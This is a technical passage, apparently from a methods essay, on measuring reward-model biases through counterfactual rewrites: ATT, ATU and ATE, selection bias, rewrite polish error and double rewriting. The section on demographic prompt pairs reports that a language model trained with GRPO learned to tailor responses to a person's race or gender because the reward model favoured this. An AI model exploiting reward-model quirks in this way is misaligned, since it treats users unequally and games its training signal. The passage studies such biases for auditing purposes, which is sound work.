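When lists are equally common in both kinds of answer, all the measures are equal. As lists become concentrated in how-to answers, the naive comparison rises from 0.5 to 4.0, the ATT rises, the ATU falls below zero, and the ATE does not change.

Selection bias can also hide an effect or reverse its sign. In *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, Gui and Veitch (2022) studied whether politeness in consumer complaints about financial companies affects the chance of a response within 15 days. In the naive comparison, polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely to get a timely response. After adjusting for the rest of the text, Gui and Veitch estimated that politeness raised the chance by 20 points. Their estimand averages over the polite complaints,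 so it is a kind of ATT, and the identity gives a selection bias of −3.8 − 20.0 = −23.8 points. If the adjustment is right, the polite complaints would have been much less likely than the others to get a timely response had they been rude. The exact figure is uncertain because, in simulations with a known answer, the method's 95% confidence intervals contained that answer only 57% to 87% of the time.

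In most fields, researchers cannot calculate selection bias directly because it depends on outcomes that nobody observed. An auditor of a reward model can estimate it from the rewrites that remove the attribute. The mean score of those rewrites minus the mean score of the responses that never had the attribute equals the selection bias plus the average rewrite error. Publishing this estimate beside the ATT would show readers how much of a naive "length bias" comes from the kinds of response that tend to be long.

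### Why attributes occur where they help

*Causal Inference: The Mixtape* illustrates these quantities with ten invented cancer patients who can have surgery or chemotherapy. One patient would live nine years longer with surgery than with chemotherapy, and another would live nine years less. A perfect doctor knows both outcomes for every patient and chooses the better one, so five patients get surgery and five get chemotherapy.

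The ATT of surgery is then 4.4 years, the ATU is −3.2 years and the ATE is 0.6 years. The surgery patients live for 7 years on average and the chemotherapy patients for 7.4, so the naive comparison is −0.4 years. Every patient who had surgery benefited from it, but the two group averages alone could make it look slightly harmful. The surgery patients would have lived only 2.6 years on average with chemotherapy, so the selection bias is 2.6 − 7.4 = −4.8 years, which more than cancels the ATT.

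If the doctor instead assigned the operations at random, the patients who had surgery would not differ systematically from the others. Across the textbook's 10,000 simulations of this, the naive comparison averages 0.59, close to the true ATE of 0.6. The comparison from any single assignment of ten patients could still be far off.

People who choose a treatment for its expected benefits act a little like the perfect doctor, so, according to the textbook, the ATT and the ATE should differ in almost all observational data about people. Writers choose attributes in a similar way. They use lists in recipes but not in condolence letters because they expect readers to prefer that. If a reward model has learned the same preferences, lists will be most common where they raise the score most, and the ATT will exceed the ATU.

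Training a language model against a reward model should strengthen this pattern. If lists raise the score for how-to questions and lower it for opinions, training will favour lists in how-to answers and discourage them in opinions. Best-of-n selection should have a similar effect, because the highest-scoring of sixteen answers is more likely to have a list if lists help with that prompt. An audit set built either way would tend to have a high ATT and a low ATU for that reward model. Answers written before the reward model existed could give quite different figures, even with the same share of lists.

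### Testing estimators by shifting a correlation

Reber and colleagues tested the naive comparison by deliberately changing where an attribute occurred, much as in the table of lists above. One test used IMDB film reviews, with length as the attribute. In place of a reward model, they used a version of DistilBERT, a small language model, trained to classify text as positive or negative. Like a reward model, this classifier takes in a text and returns a number, but it should respond to sentiment and very little to length. They therefore expected the effect of length to be close to zero, provided that length and sentiment were not strongly correlated in the classifier's own training data.

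They sorted the reviews into long positive, short positive, long negative and short negative, then drew different numbers from each group to make eleven datasets of about 9,000 reviews. These are the counts for the two extremes and the midpoint:

| Long positive | Short positive | Long negative | Short negative | Share of positive reviews that are long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,287 | 2,287 | 2,287 | 2,287 | 50% |
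| 3,430 | 1,143 | 1,143 | 3,430 | 75% |
| 4,574 | 0 | 0 | 4,574 | 100% |

The naive comparison changed sharply as the correlation grew, as the formula predicts. In the last dataset, every long review is positive and every short one is negative, so comparing long reviews with short ones means comparing positive reviews with negative ones, which is the difference the classifier was built to detect. The RATE estimator, which compares two rewrites of each review, stayed near zero throughout. Estimates from a single rewrite were also near zero but became increasingly negative as the correlation grew, a sign of the rewrite errors that the second rewrite is meant to cancel.

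The last dataset also has no overlap between length and sentiment, since it contains no short positive reviews and no long negative ones. Without further assumptions, no statistical adjustment of the original scores could separate the effects of length and sentiment. The rewriter can supply the missing texts, for example by shortening a positive review while keeping it positive.

In all eleven datasets, half the reviews are long and half are positive. Keeping these shares fixed is what makes the test informative about the ATE. Suppose that lengthening a positive review raises the classifier's score by 0.02, since it has more praise to go on, and that lengthening a negative review lowers the score by 0.02. Half the reviews are positive in every dataset, so the ATE is always

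0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × (−0.02) = 0.

The ATT, however, depends on how many of the long reviews are positive. It would rise from 0 in the first dataset to 0.02 in the last, while the ATU would fall from 0 to −0.02. Estimates of the ATE should therefore stay constant in this test, but correct estimates of the ATT or the ATU could change. If Reber and colleagues had let the share of positive reviews rise along with the correlation, the true ATE could have changed too, and a change in the estimated ATE would have been much harder to interpret.

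Fixed shares alone don't guarantee a constant ATE. Because the sizes of the four groups change, the argument also assumes that length has the same average effect on originally long and originally short reviews with the same sentiment. This assumption could fail, since shortening a 400-word review may remove most of its argument, whereas lengthening a 50-word review may only add padding. For a classifier that barely responds to length, such differences should be small, and the flat result for RATE suggests that they were.

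Reber and colleagues ran a similar test with a real reward model, ArmoRM, and an attribute that should matter to it, helpfulness. They used responses from the HelpSteer dataset, which people had rated on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. From these they built eleven datasets of about 5,150 responses each. Half the responses in every dataset were helpful and half were complex, but the share of complex responses that were helpful rose from 50% to 100% across the datasets. They expected helpfulness to have a positive effect on the reward that stayed the same as its correlation with complexity grew. The naive comparison rose with the correlation. Both rewrite estimates varied much less, and the double-rewrite estimate varied least.

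This test is weaker than the one with film reviews, because nobody knows the true effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores. A constant estimate could be wrong by the same amount in every dataset. We also can't treat the naive comparison in the first dataset as the right answer, even though helpfulness and complexity are uncorrelated there. Helpful responses are probably also more correct and more coherent, and balancing the dataset on complexity doesn't remove those differences.

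Ordinary datasets contain unplanned correlations, and the naive comparison can be badly wrong on them too. When Reber and colleagues applied both methods to several leading reward models, the naive comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. They suggest that much of the reported length bias of reward models may be an artefact of naive evaluation. One of the models, from NCSOFT, was a revision of another they tested, intended to remove several biases, including one towards length. RATE showed less improvement on length than the naive comparison did, and its results suggest that the revision may have introduced a penalty for complexity.

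By the textbook's formula, the difference between the naive comparison and RATE's ATE includes (1 − p)(ATT − ATU) as well as selection bias. For the invented lists, that term accounts for 0.9 of the total difference of 2.1. An auditor who wants to measure selection bias alone should compare the naive result with the ATT.

### The same response under two prompts

When rewrites that remove the attribute and rewrites that add it give different effects, the cause may be a real difference between the ATT and the ATU, or rewrite error. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that changed the prompts instead of the responses, so rewrite error cannot be the cause there.

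They built pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described a person as black or white, or as female or male. They used the 1,737 pairs, such as requests for cooking instructions, for which the difference should not affect the answer according to their labelling policy. A language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt. They scored each response twice with the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, once with the prompt that had produced it and once with the other prompt in the pair. To keep the response identical in both scorings, they used only responses without any demographic words that their word-swapping program would have changed.

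The attribute here belongs to the prompt. Let W = 1 if a response came from a prompt about a white person and W = 0 if it came from a prompt about a black person. The effect for a response y is

R(x_white, y) − R(x_black, y),

and for gender it is the score under the male prompt minus the score under the female one. The ATT is the average effect among responses that the language model wrote for white or male prompts, and the ATU is the average among responses it wrote for black or female prompts.

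| | ATT | ATU | ATE | Responses scoring higher under the white or male prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.331 | 0.153 | 0.243 | 69.0% |
| Gender | 0.379 | 0.088 | 0.236 | 73.8% |

Scoring with the white prompt raised the average reward by 0.331 for responses written for white prompts and by 0.153 for responses written for black prompts. The auditor has both r₁ and r₀ for every response, so the gap of 0.178 comes entirely from differences between the two groups of responses. The language model wrote somewhat differently for the two prompts, even where it used no demographic words, and the reward model gave each kind of response a relative advantage under the prompt that produced it.

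Demir and colleagues describe this as a constant preference plus an own-prompt bonus. For race, the constant is the midpoint of the ATT and the ATU, about 0.24. The bonus is half the gap between them, about 0.09. A response written for a white prompt gains 0.24 + 0.09 from the white prompt, and one written for a black prompt gains 0.24 − 0.09. For gender, the bonus is about 0.15.

The two parts need different interpretations because a reward model may add an arbitrary constant to all its scores for one prompt, and that constant does not cancel when the auditor compares scores across prompts. Most of the ATE of 0.243 may therefore be a shift that affects every response to a prompt equally and does not change which one ranks highest.

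The gap between the ATT and the ATU doesn't have this problem. Rearranging the four mean scores gives

ATT − ATU = (advantage, under the white prompt, of responses written for it) + (advantage, under the black prompt, of responses written for it),

where each advantage is measured against the responses written for the other prompt. Both advantages compare scores under a single prompt, so the constants cancel if each pair of prompts contributes equally to the two groups. The reward model gives a total advantage of 0.178 to responses that match their prompts, although the labelling policy holds that the two prompts should get the same answer.

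For training, Demir and colleagues used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that generates a group of responses to one prompt and compares each with the others. A constant preference for white prompts doesn't affect those comparisons, but the own-prompt bonus does, because it favours responses that the language model has tailored to the person's race or gender.

Demir and colleagues then trained the language model with GRPO against this reward model. Before training, responses written for the two groups, with any demographic words swapped, scored almost the same under a given prompt. After training, each group's responses scored higher under their own prompt. The language model had learned to vary its answers between prompts where the reward model favoured different answers, as the perfect doctor gives different patients different treatments. They also tried a correction designed to keep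 the two sets of scores together. It kept them closer than ordinary GRPO did, but responses still had an advantage of 0.41 to 0.97 under the prompt they were written for.

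## Adding versus removing an attribute

An auditor may measure one effect by removing an attribute from every response that has it, and a different effect by adding it to every response that lacks it. Part of the gap may be a real property of the reward model, and part may come from how the rewriter edits text. An auditor who confuses the two can report a bias of the wrong size, or even the wrong sign.

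### What each direction estimates

Write Re(y, w) for the text that a rewriter returns when asked to give response y the attribute (w = 1) or take it away (w = 0). With one rewrite per response, the estimated effects are

removing: R(x, y) − R(x, Re(y, 0)), for responses with W = 1,

adding: R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, y), for responses with W = 0.

If the rewrites are exact, the average is the ATT when the auditor removes the attribute and the ATU when the auditor adds it.

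The direction of the rewrite alone cannot then affect the result. If text A has the attribute and text B does not, the effect is R(x, A) − R(x, B) whether the auditor started from A or B, because the reward model scores each text separately, without information about which came first.

Explanations from human psychology call for caution here. Reber and colleagues, citing Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, note that human preferences are often asymmetric and suggest that we might expect the same of reward models, a conjecture they do not test. Kahneman and Tversky hold that people weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, measuring both from a reference point. A reward model that scores one text at a time has no earlier version to compare it with. Annotators' preferences could still produce something similar, for example if they lower an answer's rating more for a missing safety warning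 than they raise it for a second one. But that would be a difference between doses of the attribute, and it would appear whether the auditor added or removed warnings.

### Why the two directions disagree

Rewrites that remove an attribute start from responses that have it, while rewrites that add it start from responses that lack it, and the attribute may affect the reward differently in the two groups. The invented reward model that scores lists higher in how-to answers and lower in opinions has an ATT of 1.4 and an ATU of −0.4 with perfect rewrites. This kind of gap comes from the reward model, although its size also depends on the audit set.

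Rewrite error comes from the rewriter. *VoirDire* (2026), a paper on language models that judge responses, divides the difference between a text and its rewrite into the intended change, accidental changes to the quality being evaluated, other unintended changes, and noise in the judge's scores, though an auditor sees only the total.

When a rewriter adds and removes different amounts of an attribute (an unequal dose), the resulting gap in score changes reflects both the reward model and the rewriter's choices. Suppose a reward model adds 0.3 for each of the first three items in a list and nothing for later ones. Removing a ten-item list lowers the score by 0.9, while adding a two-item list raises it by 0.6. The diminishing return is a real property of the reward model, but the gap of 0.3 exists only because the rewriter removed ten items and added two.

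The rewriter may also lose information that it cannot restore. For example, it can make a precise answer vague by deleting a date. If it later has to make the vague answer precise without knowing the date, it must leave the answer vague, choose another detail or invent one. Removing precision and adding it then change different things in the text. This mismatch is an artifact of the rewriting, even if the reward model has good reason to value the date.

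### How polish biases each average

Language models tend to tidy whatever they rewrite. Suppose this polish makes every rewrite score e points more than the true counterfactual, so that e is the rewrite error. For a response that has the attribute, the removing rewrite scores r₀ + e, and the estimated effect is

r₁ − (r₀ + e) = effect − e.

For a response that lacks the attribute, the adding rewrite scores r₁ + e, and the estimated effect is

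(r₁ + e) − r₀ = effect + e.

Averaging over each group, and then weighting the groups by p and 1 − p, gives

estimated ATT = ATT − e,

estimated ATU = ATU + e,

estimated ATE = p(ATT − e) + (1 − p)(ATU + e) = ATE + (1 − 2p)e.

The bias changes sign because the polish is always in the rewrite, which lacks the attribute when the attribute is being removed and has it when the attribute is being added. Collecting more responses does not reduce the bias.

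In the list example, let e = 0.5. The estimated ATT is 0.9 instead of 1.4. The estimated ATU is +0.1 instead of −0.4, so an auditor who only added lists would report a slight bias in favour of lists, although adding them lowers the scores of these answers by 0.4 on average. The estimated ATE is still correct at 0.5, because half the answers have lists and the two errors cancel.

That cancellation depends on the audit set. If only 10% of the answers had lists, with the same ATT and ATU, the true ATE would be −0.22 and the estimate would be

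−0.22 + (1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = +0.18,

again with the wrong sign.

Polish also distorts the gap between the two directions. The estimated gap is ATT − ATU − 2e, which is 0.8 instead of 1.8 in the list example. If the attribute had the same effect of 0.5 on every response, the estimates would be 0 for removing and 1.0 for adding, and an auditor might mistake that difference for a property of the reward model. A clumsy rewriter, whose edits lower the score, would in that case make the estimate for removing larger than the estimate for adding.

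Real errors need not be the same size in both directions. If removing rewrites gain e₀ on average and adding rewrites gain e₁, then

estimated ATE = ATE − p·e₀ + (1 − p)·e₁,

and even a balanced audit set gives the right answer only if e₀ and e₁ are equal.

### The typo experiment

Reber and colleagues tested this bias using whether a film review starts with a vowel, an attribute that should have no effect. They took IMDB reviews and added typos only to those that started with a vowel, varying the share of misspelled words. They scored the reviews with FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, an openly available reward model, using the prompt "Write a movie review: ". Typos should lower the score, but the first letter should not affect it, so they expected the true effect of starting with a vowel to stay near zero however many typos they added.

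GPT-4o did the rewriting, and it corrected typos although nobody had asked it to. These are two of the reviews, with the attribute value of each version in brackets:

| Original | Original score | First rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with "It", many typos (W = 1) | −7.6 | −5.6 (W = 0) | −5.6 (W = 1) |
| Starts with "My", no added typos (W = 0) | −5.2 | −5.2 (W = 1) | −5.1 (W = 0) |

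With one rewrite, the estimated effect of the vowel is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 for the first review and −5.2 − (−5.2) = 0 for the second. The −2.0 is due to the typos. Comparing the two rewrites gives 0 for the first review and −0.1 for the second. GPT-4o added the vowel to the second review by changing "my girlfriend" to "an ex-girlfriend". This off-target change of fact did not alter the score to one decimal place.

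Here e₀ is large because removing the vowel also removes typos, and e₁ is close to zero because the other reviews have few typos to correct. The estimated ATE is therefore too low by about p·e₀. As the share of misspelled words rose, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative. The naive comparison did too, because the vowel reviews were the ones with typos. The estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero.

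The experiment is a favourable case for rewriting twice because a typo is easy to correct completely, is unrelated to the first letter, and can be corrected without losing information.

### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues' method, RATE, compares the first rewrite with its rewrite back to the original value, and leaves the original's score out of the calculation. For a response that has the attribute, the estimated effect is

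R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0)) = (r₁ + e) − (r₀ + e) = r₁ − r₀.

For a response that lacks the attribute, the auditor subtracts the score of Re(Re(y, 1), 0) from the score of Re(y, 1), and e cancels again. The average difference over responses that originally had the attribute still estimates the ATT, and the average over those that lacked it still estimates the ATU.

Theorem 4.1 of their paper gives conditions under which this works. It divides the features of a response other than the attribute W into those the rewriter never changes, Z, such as topic and language, and those it may change, ξ, such as grammar. It then makes two assumptions:

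1. Rewrite errors do not depend on direction. After any rewrite, ξ is a random draw from one distribution, which is the same whether the rewriter added or removed the attribute. The rewriter may correct typos only some of the time, provided it does so equally often in both directions.
2. The reward is additive. It is the sum of one part that depends on the prompt, W and Z, and another that depends on the prompt and ξ:

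R = R_WZ(x, W, Z) + R_ξ(x, ξ).

If the reward is bounded and the responses are an independent random sample from a population that includes responses with and without the attribute, then the estimates of the ATT, ATU and ATE are unbiased, and their random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

In the proof, the two rewrites have separate draws of ξ from the same distribution, so the expected value of R_ξ is the same for both and cancels. This leaves R_WZ(x, 1, z) − R_WZ(x, 0, z). Under additivity, this difference equals the effect for the original response with its original typos, because the typos contribute the same amount to Y(1) and Y(0). Additivity would fail if, for instance, a list raised the reward more in tidy prose than in sloppy prose.

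Reber and colleagues present these as sufficient conditions, meant to show that imperfect rewrites can estimate a causal effect at all. The first condition is stronger than it may look. It says that a second rewrite replaces the off-target features of the first, so the polish doesn't build up. Correcting typos fits this description, since a corrected text has no typos left to correct. A habit of making the prose more elaborate at every pass does not. If each pass adds e, the first rewrite has e and the second has 2e, and the estimates become

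ATT + e and ATU − e,

which are the single-rewrite biases with their signs reversed. An auditor can test for this by rewriting a third time. The first and third rewrites have the same intended attribute value, so under the two assumptions their average scores should match.

### Where the second rewrite fails

Reber and colleagues publish randomly drawn samples with the ArmoRM score of each version, and some show the method's limits. The first three examples below concern helpfulness, and the last concerns length.

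| Original response | Original score | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary about anxiety treatment (helpful) | 0.164 | 0.047 | 0.040 | 0.117 | −0.007 |
| Clock changes in British Columbia (helpful) | 0.156 | 0.112 | 0.087 | 0.044 | −0.025 |
| Benefits of VVMs (unhelpful) | 0.077 | 0.080 | 0.045 | 0.003 | 0.035 |
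| Advantages of solid-state drives (short) | 0.134 | 0.174 | 0.163 | 0.040 | 0.010 |

GPT-4o made the anxiety summary unhelpful by reducing it to "There are pills and talking." When asked to make that helpful again, it requested more details from the user because the summary's content was gone. The double-rewrite estimate therefore compares two unhelpful texts and shows almost no effect of helpfulness. The summary belongs to a sample of eight responses, seven of which were originally helpful. The average effect for those seven is 0.038 with one rewrite and approximately zero with two. Seven responses are far too few to estimate the ATT, but none scored higher after the two rewrites than before.

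For a response that starts out unhelpful, the loss has the opposite effect. One original response said that VVMs had protected more than a billion people from infectious diseases. Rewriting it to be helpful and then unhelpful again produced "VVMs have been around since 1996." The second rewrite removed more than the first had added, making helpfulness look more valuable than it was for the original response. Lost information thus tends to lower the double-rewrite estimate of the ATT and raise the estimate of the ATU.

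The solid-state drive example is harder to interpret. Lengthening the list raised the score by 0.040, but shortening it again lowered the score by only 0.010. Some of the 0.030 difference may come from polish, which rewriting twice is meant to exclude. But the shortened version still explains that such drives "come in smaller sizes than HDDs", while the original only named the advantage. GPT-4o may have removed less length than it added, in which case the two effects are for length changes of different sizes.

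The one-rewrite and two-rewrite effects in each row come from the same original response, so the gap between these effects cannot be due to different kinds of response in the two groups. Reber and colleagues found large differences between one-rewrite and two-rewrite estimates across several reward models, attributes and datasets, which they interpret as a reason to use two rewrites. The samples suggest that this is sound for off-target changes such as spelling, but that for an attribute such as helpfulness, which consists largely of information, the second rewrite can introduce a larger error than it removes.

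### What existing designs estimate

Published audits use several combinations of direction and starting response. Wang and colleagues define their measure using two rewrites of every sampled response, one with the attribute and one without it, so the average difference is an ATE over those responses. In practice, they usually skipped the rewrite without the attribute to save money, because most sampled responses already lacked it. Comparing an original response with a rewrite that adds the attribute gives something close to the ATU, but the difference also includes the effect of any polish from the rewriting.

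It is only close to the ATU because some of the originals already had the attribute. Wang and colleagues report how often a labelling model found each of 17 attributes before and after rewriting:

| Attribute | Present before | Present after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends with "Hope this helps!" | 0.0% | 99.7% | 99.7 points |
| Praises vigilance as responsible scepticism | 33.1% | 99.9% | 66.8 points |
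| Uses long bullets instead of short, punchy lines | 29.7% | 77.3% | 47.6 points |

If each attribute had an effect of 1.0 when it went from absent to present, and the other rewrites changed nothing, these audits would give about 1.00, 0.67 and 0.48. The ranking of biases by strength would then partly reflect how much the rewriter had to change and how often it succeeded.

Wang and colleagues argue that a bias is more credible if it appears with all three of their rewriting models, which come from different companies. Across 4,320 rewrites, the correlation between score changes was 0.53 for one pair of rewriters and 0.51 for another, so individual results depended considerably on the choice of rewriter. Averaging across rewriters reduces errors specific to one of them, but not errors from a habit that all three share, such as correcting typos.

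*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses double rewriting in one direction. GPT-4o answered each query as helpfully as possible, rewrote the answer to add or amplify a fault such as jargon or vagueness, and then rewrote it again to remove the fault. This design targets the ATU if the first answers mostly lack the fault.

The two instructions are not always exact opposites, however. To add vagueness, GPT-4o had to cover more aspects without giving detail. To remove it, GPT-4o had to choose the aspect most relevant to the query and explain it in greater depth, at roughly the same length. The vague text no longer contains the original details, so the rewriter has to supply new ones, and the off-target changes then depend on the direction of the rewrite, which violates the theorem's first assumption. The new details could also be wrong, so a reward model might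 score the vague version higher because of an error in the detailed one. The length instructions are much closer to opposites, because they call for a longer or shorter answer and no other change.

*DynaCF* (2026) describes a removing design. It takes the preferred response in each training pair, neutralizes surface features such as formatting, verbosity and tone, and measures the absolute change in its lead over the rejected response. Because the rejected response stays the same, its score cancels and the measure is

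| R(x, y) − R(x, Re(y, 0)) |.

This averages over preferred responses, which may differ from other responses with the same formatting. Taking absolute values also changes the estimand. Effects of +1 and −1 average 0, but their absolute values average 1, so the measure shows how much formatting changes the score but not whether it raises or lowers it. Random rewrite errors that would cancel in an ordinary average can also increase this one. If formatting had no effect and rewriting moved each score up or down by 0.2 at random, the measured sensitivity would be 0.2. *DynaCF* can also understate sensitivity, because it records zero when it has no valid rewrite and so treats a missing measurement as evidence of robustness.

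### Choosing responses by their scores

*RewardExplainer* uses both directions, but it chooses which response to rewrite in each direction by the response's score, which is also the outcome being measured. It trains a language model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another. An explanation names a behaviour, such as "Directly answers the question before providing additional context." A second language model then tests the explanation by adding the behaviour to the lower-scored response and removing it from the higher-scored one. Each test succeeds if the score moves in the expected direction by any amount.

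These are the success rates for explanations from an explainer based on Qwen3-4B, a small language model, in tests on 300 pairs of responses with three explanations requested for each pair:

| Reward model | Adding succeeds | Removing succeeds | Both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 59.4% | 51.7% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 55.8% | 53.3% | 42.9% |

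For FsfairX, 27% of the explanations passed the test in exactly one direction. An audit that only added the attribute, or only removed it, would have accepted many explanations that the opposite edit did not support. Requiring a pass in both directions is therefore a useful check on a single explanation. The test does not give an ATT or an ATU, because the rewrites add the attribute only to responses that lost their comparison and remove it only from responses that won.

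Selecting responses by score also biases both tests towards success, through regression to the mean. Suppose a behaviour has no effect on the reward. The lower-scored response probably has some incidental features that lower its score, and the higher-scored response some that raise it. Say these are worth −1 and +1 on average, and that any rewrite replaces them with typical features worth 0. Adding the behaviour to the lower-scored response then raises its score by 1, and removing it from the higher-scored response lowers that score by 1, so the behaviour passes both tests despite having no effect.

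The rewriter is instructed to leave mistakes and unrelated text alone, which should limit the problem. We can't tell how well this works without knowing how often an irrelevant edit would pass. *RewardExplainer* compared its rewrites with random perturbations of the same responses, but reports only the quality of those edits, not the score changes they caused.

Adding succeeded more often than removing for all three reward models. This is what polish would produce, since it raises the score in both directions and so helps one test and hinders the other. Weaker removing rewrites would have the same result. Two language models rated the edits from 1 to 10 for making the intended change and little else, on a sample of 50 response pairs:

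| Rewriting method | Judge | Adding | Removing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | GPT-5-mini | 9.38 | 7.97 |
| Direct instruction | GPT-4.1-mini | 9.44 | 8.43 |
| Guided by evidence phrases | GPT-5-mini | 9.60 | 9.32 |
| Guided by evidence phrases | GPT-4.1-mini | 9.49 | 9.19 |

Both judges rated removal lower than addition when the rewriter received only a direct instruction. The guided method nearly closed this gap by first finding the phrases that express the behaviour and telling the rewriter to edit around them. It also keeps only behaviours that are clearly present in one response and weaker or absent in the other, so some of the improvement may come from dropping difficult cases.

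The prompts also make the two rewrites change the behaviour by different amounts. An adding rewrite must strengthen the behaviour slightly, through a minimal, local edit, whereas a removing rewrite must change the response, in several places if needed, until the behaviour is no longer clearly present.

In one published example, the two edits change different things. The prompt is a question about why cattle can fly, and the behaviour is answering directly before giving context. The lower-scored response was muddled and stated that cattle "have wings or the ability to fly". The adding rewrite put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the score rose from 0.297 to 3.031. The higher-scored response already said that cattle cannot fly. The removing rewrite moved that statement to the end of the explanation, and the score fell from 7.062 to 5.750. The estimated effect is 2.734 for adding and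 1.312 for removing, but adding supplied a clear, correct answer, while removing only moved one. We therefore cannot conclude that directness affects this reward model's scores twice as much in bad answers as in good ones.

### A design that separates the causes

An auditor can separate most of these causes by rewriting in both directions and adding a same-value rewrite as a control, in which the same rewriter reworks the original but leaves the attribute unchanged. If the attribute is whether a response contains a list, the rewriter produces two versions of each response, one with a list and one without, and the version that matches the original on this attribute is the control.

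Comparing the same-value rewrite with the original estimates the polish, and comparing the two rewrites with each other removes it. For the invented list example with e = 0.5, the mean scores would be:

| | Answers with lists | Answers without lists |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| Same-value rewrite | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Opposite-value rewrite | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Polish (same-value rewrite − original) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
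| Effect from one rewrite | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Effect with the control | 4.5 − 3.1 = 1.4 | 1.5 − 1.9 = −0.4 |

The last row recovers the true ATT and ATU. It would still recover them if the polish differed between the two columns, as in the typo experiment, because each group has its own control. Both rewrites also start from the original, so the rewriter never has to restore something it deleted. For the summary about anxiety treatment, the control would have been a reworded summary with its content intact.

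The control works only if it receives the same off-target changes as the rewrite it is compared with. A model asked to leave the attribute alone may return the text unchanged, in which case the measured polish is zero and the control corrects nothing, while a model asked for a free paraphrase may change far more than it would when removing a list. The auditor should compare how much of the text each rewrite changed and adjust the control instruction until the amounts are similar.

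*BiasReducer* uses a related control when it teaches an encoder to recognize attributes inside a reward model. For verbosity and emoji, it takes the change produced by an attribute rewrite and subtracts the change produced by a matched control rewrite. It does this with the reward model's internal representation of each text, written h, instead of with scores. In the reward models it studies, the score is a linear function of h, so the same subtraction applied to the scores would give

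R(attribute rewrite) − R(control rewrite),

and the original would cancel. For formatting and confidence, it uses forward and reverse rewrites instead, and it reserves a separate component for changes that are common to many kinds of rewrite.

The control does not equalize the dose, so the auditor has to measure the dose separately in each group. For lists, the dose can be the number of items added or removed. For warmth or confidence, raters who don't know which version is the original can score how strongly each version shows the attribute. If rewrites remove eight items on average but add only three, the auditor can ask for longer lists or compare only pairs with similar changes. If the gap disappears when the doses are equal, it came from the rewriter's choice of dose.

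To find out what removal destroys, the auditor can have the rewriter remove the attribute and then restore it, and compare the result's score with that of the same-value rewrite. Both texts should have the attribute, and both have some polish from the rewriter, so a much lower score for the restored text suggests that information was lost. However, the restored text has been rewritten twice, and any extra polish from the second rewrite would hide part of the loss.

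If a gap between adding and removing the attribute remains after these checks, the most likely explanation is that the attribute affects the two groups of responses differently. The auditor can test this by comparing the two directions within one kind of response. In the list example, the gap disappears within how-to answers and within opinions.

The extra rewrites are cheap. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews and then rewrite the rewrites. Two rewrites from each original would have cost about the same, and adding the restoring rewrite would have cost about $30 more.

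## Effects that depend on the content

In the invented list example, a list adds 2 points to a how-to answer and takes 1 point from an opinion, so the ATE of 0.5 matches neither effect. If the auditor reports the two effects separately, readers can see which kind of answer scores higher with a list and work out the average effect for any mixture of the two.

### Conditional effects

A conditional effect is the average effect among responses or prompts of one kind. If K is the kind,

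τ(k) = E[r₁ − r₀ | K = k],

and the ATE weights each conditional effect by how common that kind is:

ATE = Σₖ P(K = k) × τ(k).

An ATE near zero can mean that the attribute has little effect, or that it has large effects in opposite directions on different prompts. If an attribute adds 3 points on half the prompts and subtracts 3 on the other half, the ATE is zero. These effects still matter when the reward model is used for best-of-n selection, because the candidates for one prompt compete only with each other. A penalty on other prompts therefore does not offset an unwanted bonus on that one.

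K must be something the attribute does not change, such as the topic of the prompt or the length of the original response. The length of the rewritten response does not qualify, because adding a list may also add words, and the auditor would then be grouping answers partly by how much the list lengthened them. A conditional effect shows where an effect is large but not why. How-to answers differ from opinions in subject, length and structure, and any of these differences could explain why a reward model scores their lists differently.

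### Formatting in how-to answers

Wang and colleagues measured the effects of seven formatting attributes on Skywork-V2-8B with two sets of prompts. One set had 512 prompts drawn at random from a broad mixture of datasets. For the other, language models wrote 64 requests for how-to guides to everyday tasks. GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did the rewriting, with instructions to preserve the facts, length, tone and all other formatting. The table gives the average effects with 95% confidence intervals, pooled over the three rewriters. The last column gives the difference between the two sets' effects, assuming the samples are independent.

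| Attribute | Broad prompts | How-to prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | 0.02 ± 0.14 | 2.30 ± 0.28 | 2.28 ± 0.31 |
| Link | −0.84 ± 0.14 | −0.10 ± 0.18 | 0.74 ± 0.23 |
| Emoji | −2.20 ± 0.16 | −1.48 ± 0.20 | 0.72 ± 0.26 |
| Bold | 0.39 ± 0.09 | 1.04 ± 0.17 | 0.65 ± 0.19 |
| Exclamation | −1.02 ± 0.10 | −0.64 ± 0.18 | 0.38 ± 0.21 |
| Affirmative phrase | −0.48 ± 0.08 | −0.86 ± 0.16 | −0.38 ± 0.18 |
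| Italic | −0.60 ± 0.10 | −0.74 ± 0.17 | −0.14 ± 0.20 |

An auditor with only the broad prompts would conclude that this reward model is indifferent to lists. With only the how-to prompts, the same auditor would call lists its strongest formatting preference. The broad mixture presumably contains some how-to requests of its own. If they made up 10% of it and had the same effect of 2.30, the other prompts would have an average effect of

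(0.02 − 0.1 × 2.30) / 0.9 = −0.23,

so the reward model would slightly dislike lists elsewhere.

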